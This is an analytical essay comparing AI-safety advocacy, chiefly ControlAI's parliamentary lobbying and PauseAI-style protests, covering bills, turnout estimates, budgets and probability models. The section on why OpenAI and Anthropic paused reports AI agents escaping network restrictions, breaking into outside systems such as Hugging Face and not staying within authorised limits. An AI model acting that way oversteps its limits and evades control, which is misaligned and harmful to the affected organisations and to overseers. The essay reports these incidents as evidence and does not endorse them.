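The forms of support are harder to compare than the speeds. lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment and the Big Ask's motion as "moderate-high". That rating seems generous to ControlAI, because its statement asks for regulation that Labour had already promised, while the motion backed a kind of law that no country had. A councillor's pledge on an online form and a voter's promise on a doorstep are different again, since neither could put a new law before parliament, however many people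 made them.

The paper discloses that its authors' group, Torchbearer Community, has close ties to ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied some of the figures privately and had a chance to comment on the draft. The number of signatures is fairly easy to check, so bias is more likely to have affected the choice of campaigns and the ratings for commitment and novelty. The paper goes on to call more money for ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, a claim that needs much stronger evidence than a count of signatures.

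An MP's signature also stops being useful to a campaign if she loses her seat. The Conservative Environment Network took 15 years to recruit more than 130 MPs and had 49 left after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. ControlAI has partly protected itself by recruiting from several parties.

### The Big Ask and its climate law

Parliament passed the laws that two of the eight campaigns had asked for. In 2015 it legislated for a referendum on EU membership, and lgonza and the co-author say the People's Pledge contributed to this. The Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act, is the more useful contrast with ControlAI because it relied heavily on letters from voters. Eventually 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed its motion, but the government announced a climate bill before they had all signed, 18 months after the campaign launched.

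ControlAI's campaign, measured from December 2024, reached the same 18-month point in June 2026, when the government had announced no bill on superintelligence. Three months later it had a backbench bill and a refusal from ministers. ControlAI got its own draft into parliament faster than the Big Ask got its law, but only the Big Ask persuaded the government to act.

The comparison between Friends of the Earth's climate campaign and ControlAI's work favours mass letter-writing, though by less than the outcome suggests. Friends of the Earth had perhaps 10 to 20 people working on parliament, several times as many as ControlAI, and did not have to convince politicians that the problem existed. It was also lucky that David Cameron had just taken over the Conservative Party, wanted to win green voters and backed a climate bill. Labour could then act without fearing an attack from its main rival.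 No British party leader has yet made it similarly safe for the government to act on superintelligence.

ControlAI combines briefings with messages from constituents, as the Big Ask combined letters with other tactics. The group reports that by January 2026 more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its online tools to send their lawmakers over 160,000 messages (ControlAI, 2026). García Martínez credits constituents' emails with making the issue more prominent for MPs just as support began to spread. An MP who signed after a briefing may also have heard from voters, so the British campaign cannot show how well briefings work on their own.

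### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with far fewer people. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide and more than 90 congressional offices. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee each, the combined number of lawmakers it had briefed rose from about 50 to over 100 in the first two months of 2026. The method evidently works for getting meetings outside Britain.

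Campaigning has had its most visible result in Canada. ControlAI says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where Miotti, a colleague and several allies testified. The allies included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Hearings put arguments on the public record and let members question witnesses, but they don't commit legislators to passing a law. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign for a prohibition. It has reported briefings in Germany but no comparable action by the Bundestag.

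In the United States, campaigners working the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time jobs briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices, in around nine months. A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act followed in July 2026. It is probably the shutdown bill that ControlAI supports. Like the British amendment, it would let companies keep training AI models.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Sobel's definition depends on what an AI could do to national security, whereas the American one would also cover a system that only equals people at many kinds of work. Read literally, it might apply to some products already on sale. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces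 Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), companies that broke the law could be forced to close, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

Nothing shows that a campaign group prompted the American bill. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced it on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which pointed to frightening new stories about companies losing control of their technology. MeriTalk reports that the office cited the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sanders had already been calling for a moratorium on data centres since the previous December. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

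Both groups could still have had some influence. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's, according to Pinsent Masons, and the pause in the House version uses the same threshold as PauseAI, 10²⁵ operations. But the EU's AI Act uses that number too, so congressional staff could easily have taken it from there. Some of the most useful support came from inside the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them.

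### What organised volunteers have done in parliaments

PauseAI has achieved less in legislatures, though more than its reputation for protest suggests. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, says it proposed and helped to organise a December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs discuss issues without voting on laws. The branch sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several speakers had signed its open letter to Google DeepMind that August.

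The branch believes this put it in a "strong position" to work with the same MPs on legislation. One commenter on its account asked how it knew this, how many MPs had used its notes, and how many lasting relationships it had formed. These questions matter because an MP may accept help with a speech and never reply to the group again. The commenter was also doubtful about a screening in parliament of a documentary on California's attempt to regulate AI, and recalled that only one or two MPs had come.

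PauseAI UK has also asked for measures well short of a pause. It proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that the AI Security Institute would learn of cyberattacks that used AI in new ways. Written evidence published by UK Parliament describes a similar scheme, in which companies would flag incidents involving machine learning, the national response team would pass them to the institute, and the institute would look for patterns and warn other operators. The branch is also campaigning for a law on liability for harm from AI, which it considers the most useful bill Britain could realistically pass soon.

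In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament that brought together its volunteers, MEPs and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the parliament, suggested that the act's code of practice could be extended, without a new law, to AI systems that companies use internally but have not released. PauseAI hopes to work with him on this. Several volunteers later met their own MEPs, but neither the conference nor those meetings have changed any rules yet.

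After attending a training conference in London in June 2025, PauseAI Germany organised a petition that 150 German professors signed. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers, which is a lot for a group that relies on volunteers, but the count does not show how many offices they reached or what anyone agreed to. ControlAI's American figure counts offices, but it also does not show how many now support a ban.

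### Who can claim the credit?

ControlAI and PauseAI UK both include the Westminster Hall debate in their accounts of their success. García Martínez lists MPs' calls for a prohibition in December's debates among the signs that ControlAI's message was spreading, while PauseAI UK says the Westminster Hall debate was its idea. Both accounts can be true, since an MP might have learned of the danger from ControlAI, heard from constituents, and then read out a speech that PauseAI had drafted. PauseAI has the better claim to credit for the debate itself, and ControlAI for some of the opinions MPs expressed in it. If neither group had existed, there would probably still have been some debate about AI that winter, but with fewer MPs asking for a ban on superintelligence.

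PauseAI and ControlAI could argue in the same way over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which both tried to amend. If ministers later add a duty to report AI incidents, PauseAI can point to its proposal and ControlAI to the report on AI emergencies in NC12. But officials might have thought of the duty without either group, after reading about the summer's break-ins.

Even more groups claim credit for Burnham's change of position at the end of November. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. ControlAI had about 125 supporters by then. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also promised to put AI safety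 at the top of the G20's agenda, announced a cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international "Manchester Compact".

One commentator quoted by The Week thought it had taken a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to get Burnham interested. Liam Byrne, who chairs a select committee, pointed instead to his committee's report of a fortnight earlier, which he wrote had set out many of the same principles (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

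Backbench pressure may have made Burnham's shift easier, but it was probably not the main cause. ControlAI could answer that its supporters had asked him in September to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement. He did take up that forum, but he did not pursue the ban they wanted. His four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and none limits how capable AI may become. The timing also favours the other explanations, since 125 signatures had not made AI a priority for him in July and the attack came shortly before he spoke.

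ControlAI can most credibly claim credit for Sobel's bill. The group wrote the text, advertised for a sponsor and found Sobel among its own supporters. The summer's incidents gave him a good moment to introduce the bill, but without ControlAI he would not have had such a bill ready.

### Where the results stand on the ladder

The ladder's five rungs are informing a lawmaker (1), public support (2), action in parliament (3), a national law (4) and a treaty (5). A debate or hearing belongs on the third rung because it is an action in parliament, even if it leads to no vote. Many of these actions were for something less than a halt, so the table separates them from actions for a halt.

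| Result | Rung | For a halt? | Best claim to credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's briefings in four countries | 1 | Mostly | ControlAI |
| PauseAI US's 194 meetings | 1 | Yes | PauseAI US |
| European Parliament conference, February 2026 | 1 | Partly | PauseAI |
| 125 signatures on the UK statement, May 2026 | 2 | No | ControlAI |
| Letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, September 2026 | 2 | Yes | ControlAI |
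| Westminster Hall debate, December 2025 | 3 | Partly | PauseAI UK, with help from ControlAI's briefings |
| Lords debates, January 2026 | 3 | Partly | ControlAI and peers with a prior interest |
| Canadian hearings | 3 | No | ControlAI |
| Amendment NC12, March 2026 | 3 | No | ControlAI and Sobel |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September 2026 | 3 | Yes | ControlAI and Sobel |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | 3 | Yes | Sanders and Casar |
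| Lake's Commons debate, November 2026 | 3 | Partly | Lake, a ControlAI supporter |

No one has got past the third rung, and only the two September bills reached it with a proposal for a halt. ControlAI can fairly claim credit for one of them. PauseAI's highest result is the Westminster Hall debate, which is on the same rung but required much less of the MPs who took part. Lawmakers can take any of these steps without the government's agreement. In Britain, a bill needs that agreement to reach the fourth rung, and neither group has obtained it yet.

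## How large the AI protests have been and whether they moved companies

A protest at an AI company's office could in principle bring about a halt sooner than a bill could, because the company can stop training a model without waiting for legislation. Many AI marches have gone to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The size of a march presumably affects how seriously a company takes it, but the size of AI marches is often uncertain.

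### Counting the marchers

For the first two years, hardly anyone published attendance figures. PauseAI held its first protest in Brussels in May 2023, during an AI event featuring Sam Altman, according to Longterm Wiki. That October, supporters planned protests in seven places across six countries and advertised them as *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) confirmed that the protests took place but gave no attendance figures. PauseAI UK says that by about the spring of 2025 its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

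Turnout estimates differ even for the London march of 28 February 2026, which several people tried to count. PauseAI (2026) announced a turnout of more than 300 the same day. Transformer put the peak at about 300, while Pull the Plug, which co-organised the march, estimated 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. Both could be right, since people arrive late and leave early. PauseAI UK later called its own figure of 300 highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

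Stop the AI Race, a group led by Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside DeepMind in 2025, organized the larger San Francisco marches. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported about 400 people at the group's July march. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported half as many. Sloan, who was there, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". The group marched again in September, past Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) described "dozens" of protesters, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen.

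More groups joined the protests in the autumn. In August climate activists, civil rights leaders and unions launched Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that organised a national walkout on 20 October, according to KQED. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United among the partners. In November protesters gathered in about 20 cities to ask for a treaty, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, and others protested on both American coasts over Anthropic's stock market listing, according to the Arabic news site Elbadil (2026). PauseAI UK then marched towards Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

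| Date | Place | Turnout | Who reported it | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels | No count | – | PauseAI |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven places in six countries | No count | – | PauseAI |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | No count | Gordon (countries only) | PauseAI |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | London | About 300 at peak | Transformer | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble |
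| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Trazzi, quoted by Financial Express | Stop the AI Race |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200 to about 400 | Hindustan Times; Financial Express | Stop the AI Race |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez | Stop the AI Race |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen in San Francisco | KQED | Irreplaceable and partners |
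| 14 November 2026 | About 20 cities | About 150 in San Francisco, 100 in Paris | La Nación | Stop the AI Race; Pause IA in Paris |
| 19 November 2026 | New York and San Francisco | About 30 and about 90 | Elbadil | Several groups, including Ban RSI |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" | Anews | PauseAI UK |

Organisers supplied several of these numbers, including Trazzi's for March and Pause IA's for Paris, and they have an interest in high ones. The September and October protests and the one at Anthropic's listing took place on working days, when few people can march. The July and 14 November marches were both on Saturdays, so they are easier to compare, and the San Francisco crowd was at least a quarter smaller in November. Some people may have gone to protests closer to home that day, because other cities were holding their own. Nobody has published a total for all the cities.

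### Small marches, wide coverage

AI protests get a lot of press for their size. PauseAI UK says MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal covered the London march of February 2026. In September, local television and an African news site covered a protest by about two dozen people in San Francisco. A conference there probably helped attract coverage, since it had brought some 43,000 people to the city and its speakers included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

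News coverage often obscures the demand for a halt. Marchers in London in November carried placards reading "Just don't build AGI", but Anews reported in its headline and first sentence that they wanted stricter regulation. Financial Express linked the July march to layoffs in its headline and listed rising rents and environmental harm among the marchers' concerns. People who saw only the headlines might reasonably think the protesters wanted better rules for AI, which many politicians who oppose a halt would also support.

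Some of the coverage has been bad for the groups. After the attack on Altman's home in April, StopAI's Valerie Sizemore told Goldman that some members were worried about being too closely associated with it.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has roughly doubled every seven months. If so, and if 300 people came in February 2026, the turnout *m* months later should be

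300 × 2^(m/7).

By November 2026, nine months later, that gives about 730 people. Reaching the million marchers in the branch's scenario for Britain would take

log₂(1,000,000 / 300) ≈ 11.7

more doublings, or about 82 months, which means around the end of 2032 unless a catastrophe brings people out sooner.

Anews and Yeni Safak both reported that the November march drew "hundreds", and nobody seems to have published a more exact figure. "Hundreds" could mean 730 people, but both outlets also reported February's turnout of more than 300, and their reporters would probably have mentioned it if they knew the crowd had more than doubled. PauseAI UK had aimed to at least double February's turnout at its next big protest, so it also had a strong reason to publicise a count of 600 or more.

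PauseAI UK wrote that it and Pull the Plug were represented in equal numbers at the February march, so only about 150 of the marchers came through PauseAI. The branch thinks 150 is a little low, because PauseAI had more sign-ups and many people came for both groups. Starting from 150 delays reaching a million by one doubling, to the middle of 2033. But it makes the November turnout look better by comparison, because PauseAI UK appears to have been the sole organiser that month.

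| If November's turnout was | Doubling time, starting from 300 | Doubling time, starting from 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | No growth | 9 months |
| 400 | 22 months | 6 months |
| 500 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 730 | 7 months | 4 months |

The claim is therefore probably false of marchers in general, but it may well be true of the people PauseAI recruits. Whether it is true of recruits is more relevant to how well PauseAI organises, but a prime minister facing a protest would care only whether it is true of everyone marching.

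I would not put much weight on the trend in either case. When a reader pointed out that the February 2025 protest had been unusually small, the branch explained that its main organiser had been busy, and that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into a protest. The low turnout also contradicts the claim by the branch's director, Joseph Miller, in the press release for the 2026 march that "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last". If turnout depends on organisers' time, it will keep doubling only if that time grows too. The branch expects AI progress to draw in many of the new protesters, but its explanation of the bad year suggests that progress alone isn't enough to make people attend.

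Protests in San Francisco by Trazzi's group, which is separate from PauseAI, provide a rough check on whether AI protests in general are doubling in size every seven months. Nearly 200 people came in March, so at that rate about 430 would have come on 14 November. About 150 did, which makes such general growth less likely. The shortfall isn't evidence about PauseAI UK's honesty, because Trazzi's group never claimed to be growing that fast.

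### The letter to Demis Hassabis

The PauseAI UK campaign most likely to have changed a company's behaviour was an open letter to Demis Hassabis, published in August 2025 and signed by more than 60 British politicians. They complained that Google DeepMind had broken the safety commitments it made at the Seoul summit. According to a TIME story that accompanied the letter, DeepMind had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

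PauseAI UK notes the sequence without quite claiming credit. That seems right, because there is only one model before the letter and one after it, and several other things could explain the difference. The institute may have pressed for access itself. Google may already have planned to share Gemini 3 Pro, because it was more capable or because the earlier release had been a lapse. TIME's story might have embarrassed the company even without the politicians. It would help to know whether Google had shared earlier models before release, and whether anyone at Google or the institute remembers the letter coming up when they arranged the tests.

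Still, I find some influence plausible. The request was specific, Google had already promised something like it, and it was easy for the company to grant. A request for a halt has none of these advantages. The letter is therefore better evidence that campaigners can hold a company to an easy promise than that they can get it to make one as demanding as a halt.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

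In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work, which looks more like what the marchers had asked for. In July, according to Yeni Safak's summary, OpenAI's agents had got round network restrictions during internal testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency.

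OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the first stops. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the later ones.

| Date | What the company stopped | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
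| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' break-ins during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools | An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| 28 September | OpenAI reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |

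The Associated Press instead attributed OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The reported reasons are incidents and test results, and do not include pressure from campaigners.

The companies' stated reasons can't settle whether protesters influenced the pauses, because a company might not want to admit it. The dates can't settle it either, because the July march took place on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. But Stop the AI Race had already made its demand in March, and Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not responded to it directly. The details of the pauses also fit the incidents better than they fit the demand. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped the particular activities that had gone wrong, rather than making the mutual promise to stop that the marchers had asked for, and OpenAI said it would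 resume training once it was confident of its safeguards.

These pauses still help the campaigners' case, because they show that a company can stop at short notice when its own staff think the danger is real. Trazzi told the July marchers that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop", but within weeks OpenAI stopped part of its training without waiting for other companies to do the same. A two-week pause sets a company back far less than an open-ended halt would, so this does not show that a company would give up its lead.

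Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has come closest to making the promise the marchers wanted. In January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so". Stop the AI Race's marches can't have prompted that answer, because they began in March. Trazzi had made almost the same demand of Hassabis during a hunger strike four months earlier, but nothing links the strike to the journalist's question or Hassabis's answer. PauseAI quoted Hassabis's position in its February press release and asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to match it.

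In September Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Coordinating the pace could one day lead to the mutual promise that the marchers want, but evaluators slow development only if the company has agreed to act on what they find.

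Amodei's published worries are about the technology. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". Financial Express reported that he had also warned in June, before the larger San Francisco march, that rapid progress was creating "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". Chief executives evidently have some influence on protesters too. On 19 November, a representative of the campaign group Ban RSI called outside Anthropic's office for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, a danger that Amodei had helped to publicise.

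Protesters might have more success with the companies' employees. Some employees signed an open letter with nearly the same title as Amodei's essay, *Pacing the Frontier*. AI workers were among the July marchers, and in September the protesters urged staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits, according to Africanews. Researchers who are already uneasy may find it easier to sign a letter when protesters are making the same argument. But employees also learn about failed tests before anyone else, and may have signed without any encouragement from protesters. Interviews with the signatories could distinguish between these explanations, but nobody seems to have done them.

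As far as anyone can tell, the marches had even less influence on the White House accord of 29 September. Trump signed it with six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could comply with all of it and keep training larger models. Twelve days before the signing, Trazzi said that industry leaders had asked the US government to regulate AI and that the government had refused. If he is right, the companies already wanted government oversight, and the accord gave them a mild form of it.

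Stop the AI Race seems to expect less of AI companies than it did in the summer. In July it addressed chief executives, but by 14 November it was asking Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Clémence Peyrot, who runs PauseAI's French branch, said companies could not be trusted to guarantee people's safety, La Nación reported. Five days later Anthropic completed a stock market listing that raised about $81 billion to keep developing its Claude models, according to Elbadil.

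### Did the incidents enlarge the movement?

PauseAI predicts that warning shots will bring people into the movement, and the summer of 2026 provided several. Its volunteer sign-ups jumped to 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning, but there is no sign of a comparable jump in street turnout. The July march in San Francisco serves as a baseline because it took place five days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and no later protest in the city came close to its size. In London, the crowd went from about 300 to somewhere in the hundreds, with no exact count available.

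The 681 sign-ups were perhaps too few to produce a large march. PauseAI's confederation covered 17 countries that autumn, so an even split would have been about 40 people per country. Even if all of them had turned up in their own capitals, a march of 300 would have grown only to 340.

Protests spread to more places, with the October walkout reaching 50 cities and campuses. But only about two dozen people gathered at OpenAI's office, a poor turnout for an event whose partners included a national nurses' union and the Women's March. Irreplaceable launched only weeks after the break-in, but the break-in probably didn't prompt it, because founders from so many organisations must have been talking for longer than that. They said their purpose was to give "voice to anxiety and anger about AI", and the signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".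 Irreplaceable wants a freeze so that the public and Congress can set rules, and good rules might satisfy many of its supporters.

Three marchers quoted in reports of the London protest in November, by contrast, sounded like people who had accepted PauseAI's argument about superintelligence, rather than newcomers alarmed by an attack on a company's servers. A 33-year-old called Chris told Anadolu Agency that he wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems, and that the extinction risk was separate from worries about cyber security, though those were important too. The two other marchers quoted by Yeni Safak also talked about extinction, and none of the three gave the summer's break-ins as a reason for coming. Three people can't speak for hundreds, however, and news of the break-ins may have reminded other marchers of a fear they already had.

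## What each route costs and whether the two work better together

PauseAI UK, which organised November's march in London, costs around £100,000 a year to run. The international PauseAI organisation paid PauseAI UK's bills until the middle of 2026, so this spending is probably included in the total of under $600,000 that PauseAI has spent since 2023. ControlAI seems to spend about ten times as much per year as PauseAI, although its donor material doesn't include a total.

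### Budgets

| Organisation | Spending per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Under $200,000 on average | Its own total for about three years |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 | Its own figure for 2026 |
| PauseAI US | About $300,000 | Its director's budget in late 2024 |
| ControlAI | Perhaps $2 million | An estimate, explained below |

*AMA* (Elmore, 2024) gives a budget for PauseAI US of $260,000 a year for salaries, about $24,000 for operating costs and $7,500 to $15,000 for events. The group had three employees in 2026, so it may still spend a similar amount.

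ControlAI's spending is harder to estimate. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) mentions a team of fewer than 15 people and "a small budget compared to the scale of the problem". Fournes puts that budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's, which would make it about $2 million a year. That figure is plausible, since twelve employees at an assumed $100,000 each would cost $1.2 million, and ControlAI also pays for advertising. It reports about 200 million views of its adverts and unpaid posts. If it bought half of those views at $9 per thousand, the YouTube price that Miotti and colleagues use, it spent another $900,000, for a total of $2.1 million.

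PauseAI continued past its October 2026 deadline. Fournes was still chief executive that month, and the French and British branches held protests in November. But the extra donation only covered about two more months, and it is unclear whether PauseAI has since found the money to keep its paid staff into 2027. The November protests are little evidence that it has, because chapters can organise them without much central help. If the money runs out, PauseAI plans to return to being run by volunteers, and its Australian branch says it would carry on regardless.

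PauseAI UK came just as close to running out of money. When it appealed for donations in 2026, it had about three months of funding left at minimal spending. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether it really had a month to find £25,000, roughly three months' costs.

PauseAI's most ambitious budget is 7% of what ControlAI is asking donors for. PauseAI says $300,000 a year would keep its executive team and two conferences going. About $1 million would pay for regional organisers, a policy director and new chapters in Asia, and $3.5 million would add lobbyists and paid advertising. ControlAI wants $50 million a year, which would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, about $16 million of advertising and teams in every G7 country.

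ControlAI guesses that there is a 10% chance of a ban with $50 million a year and about a 30% chance with $500 million. By those figures, the first $50 million would add 0.2 percentage points per million dollars, and the next $450 million would add only about 0.04. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* asked why the higher figure should be 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%, and the plan has no calculation that answers this.

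### The price of a signature

Three staff worked for 16 months to win ControlAI's 125 British signatures. That is four years of work, or about seven working days per signature. At $100,000 per employee, each signature cost

$400,000 / 125 = $3,200.

But the three staff also relied on ControlAI's research, website and advertising. Including the cost of the whole organisation, $2 million a year, raises the price to about $21,000. Dividing PauseAI UK's annual budget by the 300 people who marched in February 2026 gives £333 per marcher, or £667 if only half of them came through PauseAI.

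None of these prices measures progress towards a halt. ControlAI could lower the price of a signature by deleting the sentence about extinction, but each signature would then be worth less. A signature's value also depends on how many the campaign already has. It takes 100 MPs to end a Friday debate, so the hundredth to sign could matter a great deal, while the sixtieth might make no difference. Marchers differ in value too, since one may forget about AI after the march and another may start a chapter.

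### A worked estimate

Donors would do better to ask how much their money changes the chance of a halt. Nobody knows, but a rough calculation can show which route is better under different beliefs.

The critic of PauseAI UK's mass-march scenario multiplied the chances of continued doubling, a large enough warning shot and government action to get

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

A matching chain for lobbying should end in the same place, with the British government offering to negotiate a global pause. Suppose that:

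- ControlAI has a 0.5 chance of getting 200 MPs to back a halt;
- there is a 0.2 chance of an AI incident that forces ministers to reconsider, which can be smaller than the one the marchers need;
- ministers then have a 0.1 chance of making the offer.

I made these numbers up for illustration. They give

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Lobbying starts with twice protest's chance of success, but small changes in belief could erase that lead. Each row below changes one belief and keeps the others fixed as far as possible.

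| Change | Marches | Lobbying | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.0% | Lobbying |
| Protests keep doubling: 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8% | 1.0% | Lobbying |
| Large warning shot: 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | Neither |
| Government acts on a march: 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.5% | 1.0% | Marches |
| ControlAI wins 200 MPs: 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.4% | Marches |
| Smaller incident: 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5% | 2.0% | Lobbying |
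| Ministers give way to MPs: 0.1 to 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.2% | Marches |

The third row uses PauseAI UK's estimate of the chance of a warning shot. This estimate raises both results because a large incident would also be enough for the lobbyists, so their chance of a suitable incident must also be at least 0.3.

How a government responds to pressure matters most here because it is the least certain factor. A reasonable person could put the probability of a favorable response at 0.02 or at 0.5, a 25-fold difference, whereas a 0.5 chance that protests keep growing could at most double.

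Now suppose PauseAI is right that lobbying works only when organised voters stand behind it. The lobbying chain then needs a fourth factor, the chance that such a constituency exists. PauseAI UK's estimates of its chance of recruiting 10,000 dedicated volunteers, 20% with its present staff and about 50% with a staff of ten, can stand in for it:

- with present staff: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2%
- with a staff of ten: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%

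Lobbying's chance of success drops from twice that of the marches to less than half, and PauseAI UK's hiring would bring the two level. If ControlAI instead became certain to win over its 200 MPs while PauseAI UK stayed small, lobbying's chance would reach only 0.4%. On these assumptions, someone who cared only about making lobbying work should pay for organisers.

That conclusion is fragile. It assumes that the 0.1 chance of ministers giving way applies when a constituency exists. If 0.1 was already an average over cases with and without one, the fourth factor counts the same problem twice. PauseAI UK also made its estimates while it was raising money. And each route may depend on the other, since a prime minister facing a million marchers would need a workable proposal, which PauseAI mostly leaves to groups like ControlAI.

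Neither chain includes the chance that the United States and China accept the offer. Including it would make both totals much smaller but wouldn't change which is larger. The totals also don't show what a donation would change. PauseAI UK points out that it would continue in some form without more funding, so a donor is paying only for what the money adds to its protests.

### Moyer's four roles

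The assumption that lobbying needs a constituency comes from PauseAI's wider claim that briefers and organisers need each other. Da Rui and Fournes base that claim on the Movement Action Plan of Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist. Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once, and that it tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

| Role | What people in it do | Who fills it on AI, according to PauseAI |
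|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal | The informed public, science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton |
| Change Agent | Organise citizens and build coalitions | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Rebel | Force the issue into view through defiance | Groups that draw on general hostility to AI |

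Most people would probably call PauseAI a Rebel because it holds protests. Da Rui and Fournes say its protests are meant to show the size and seriousness of a constituency, and that looking like a Rebel would damage its credibility. They value radical activists for widening the range of acceptable opinion but refuse to ally with any group they expect to encourage violence. These positions can fit together, because research on radical flanks suggests that moderates benefit when people can tell them apart from radicals.

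Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a rule of thumb, which seems right. Almost any successful movement had some people who organised and some who negotiated, so sorting them into roles afterwards proves little. The scheme also includes no estimate of how much of each role a movement needs, which a donor choosing between PauseAI and ControlAI would want to know.

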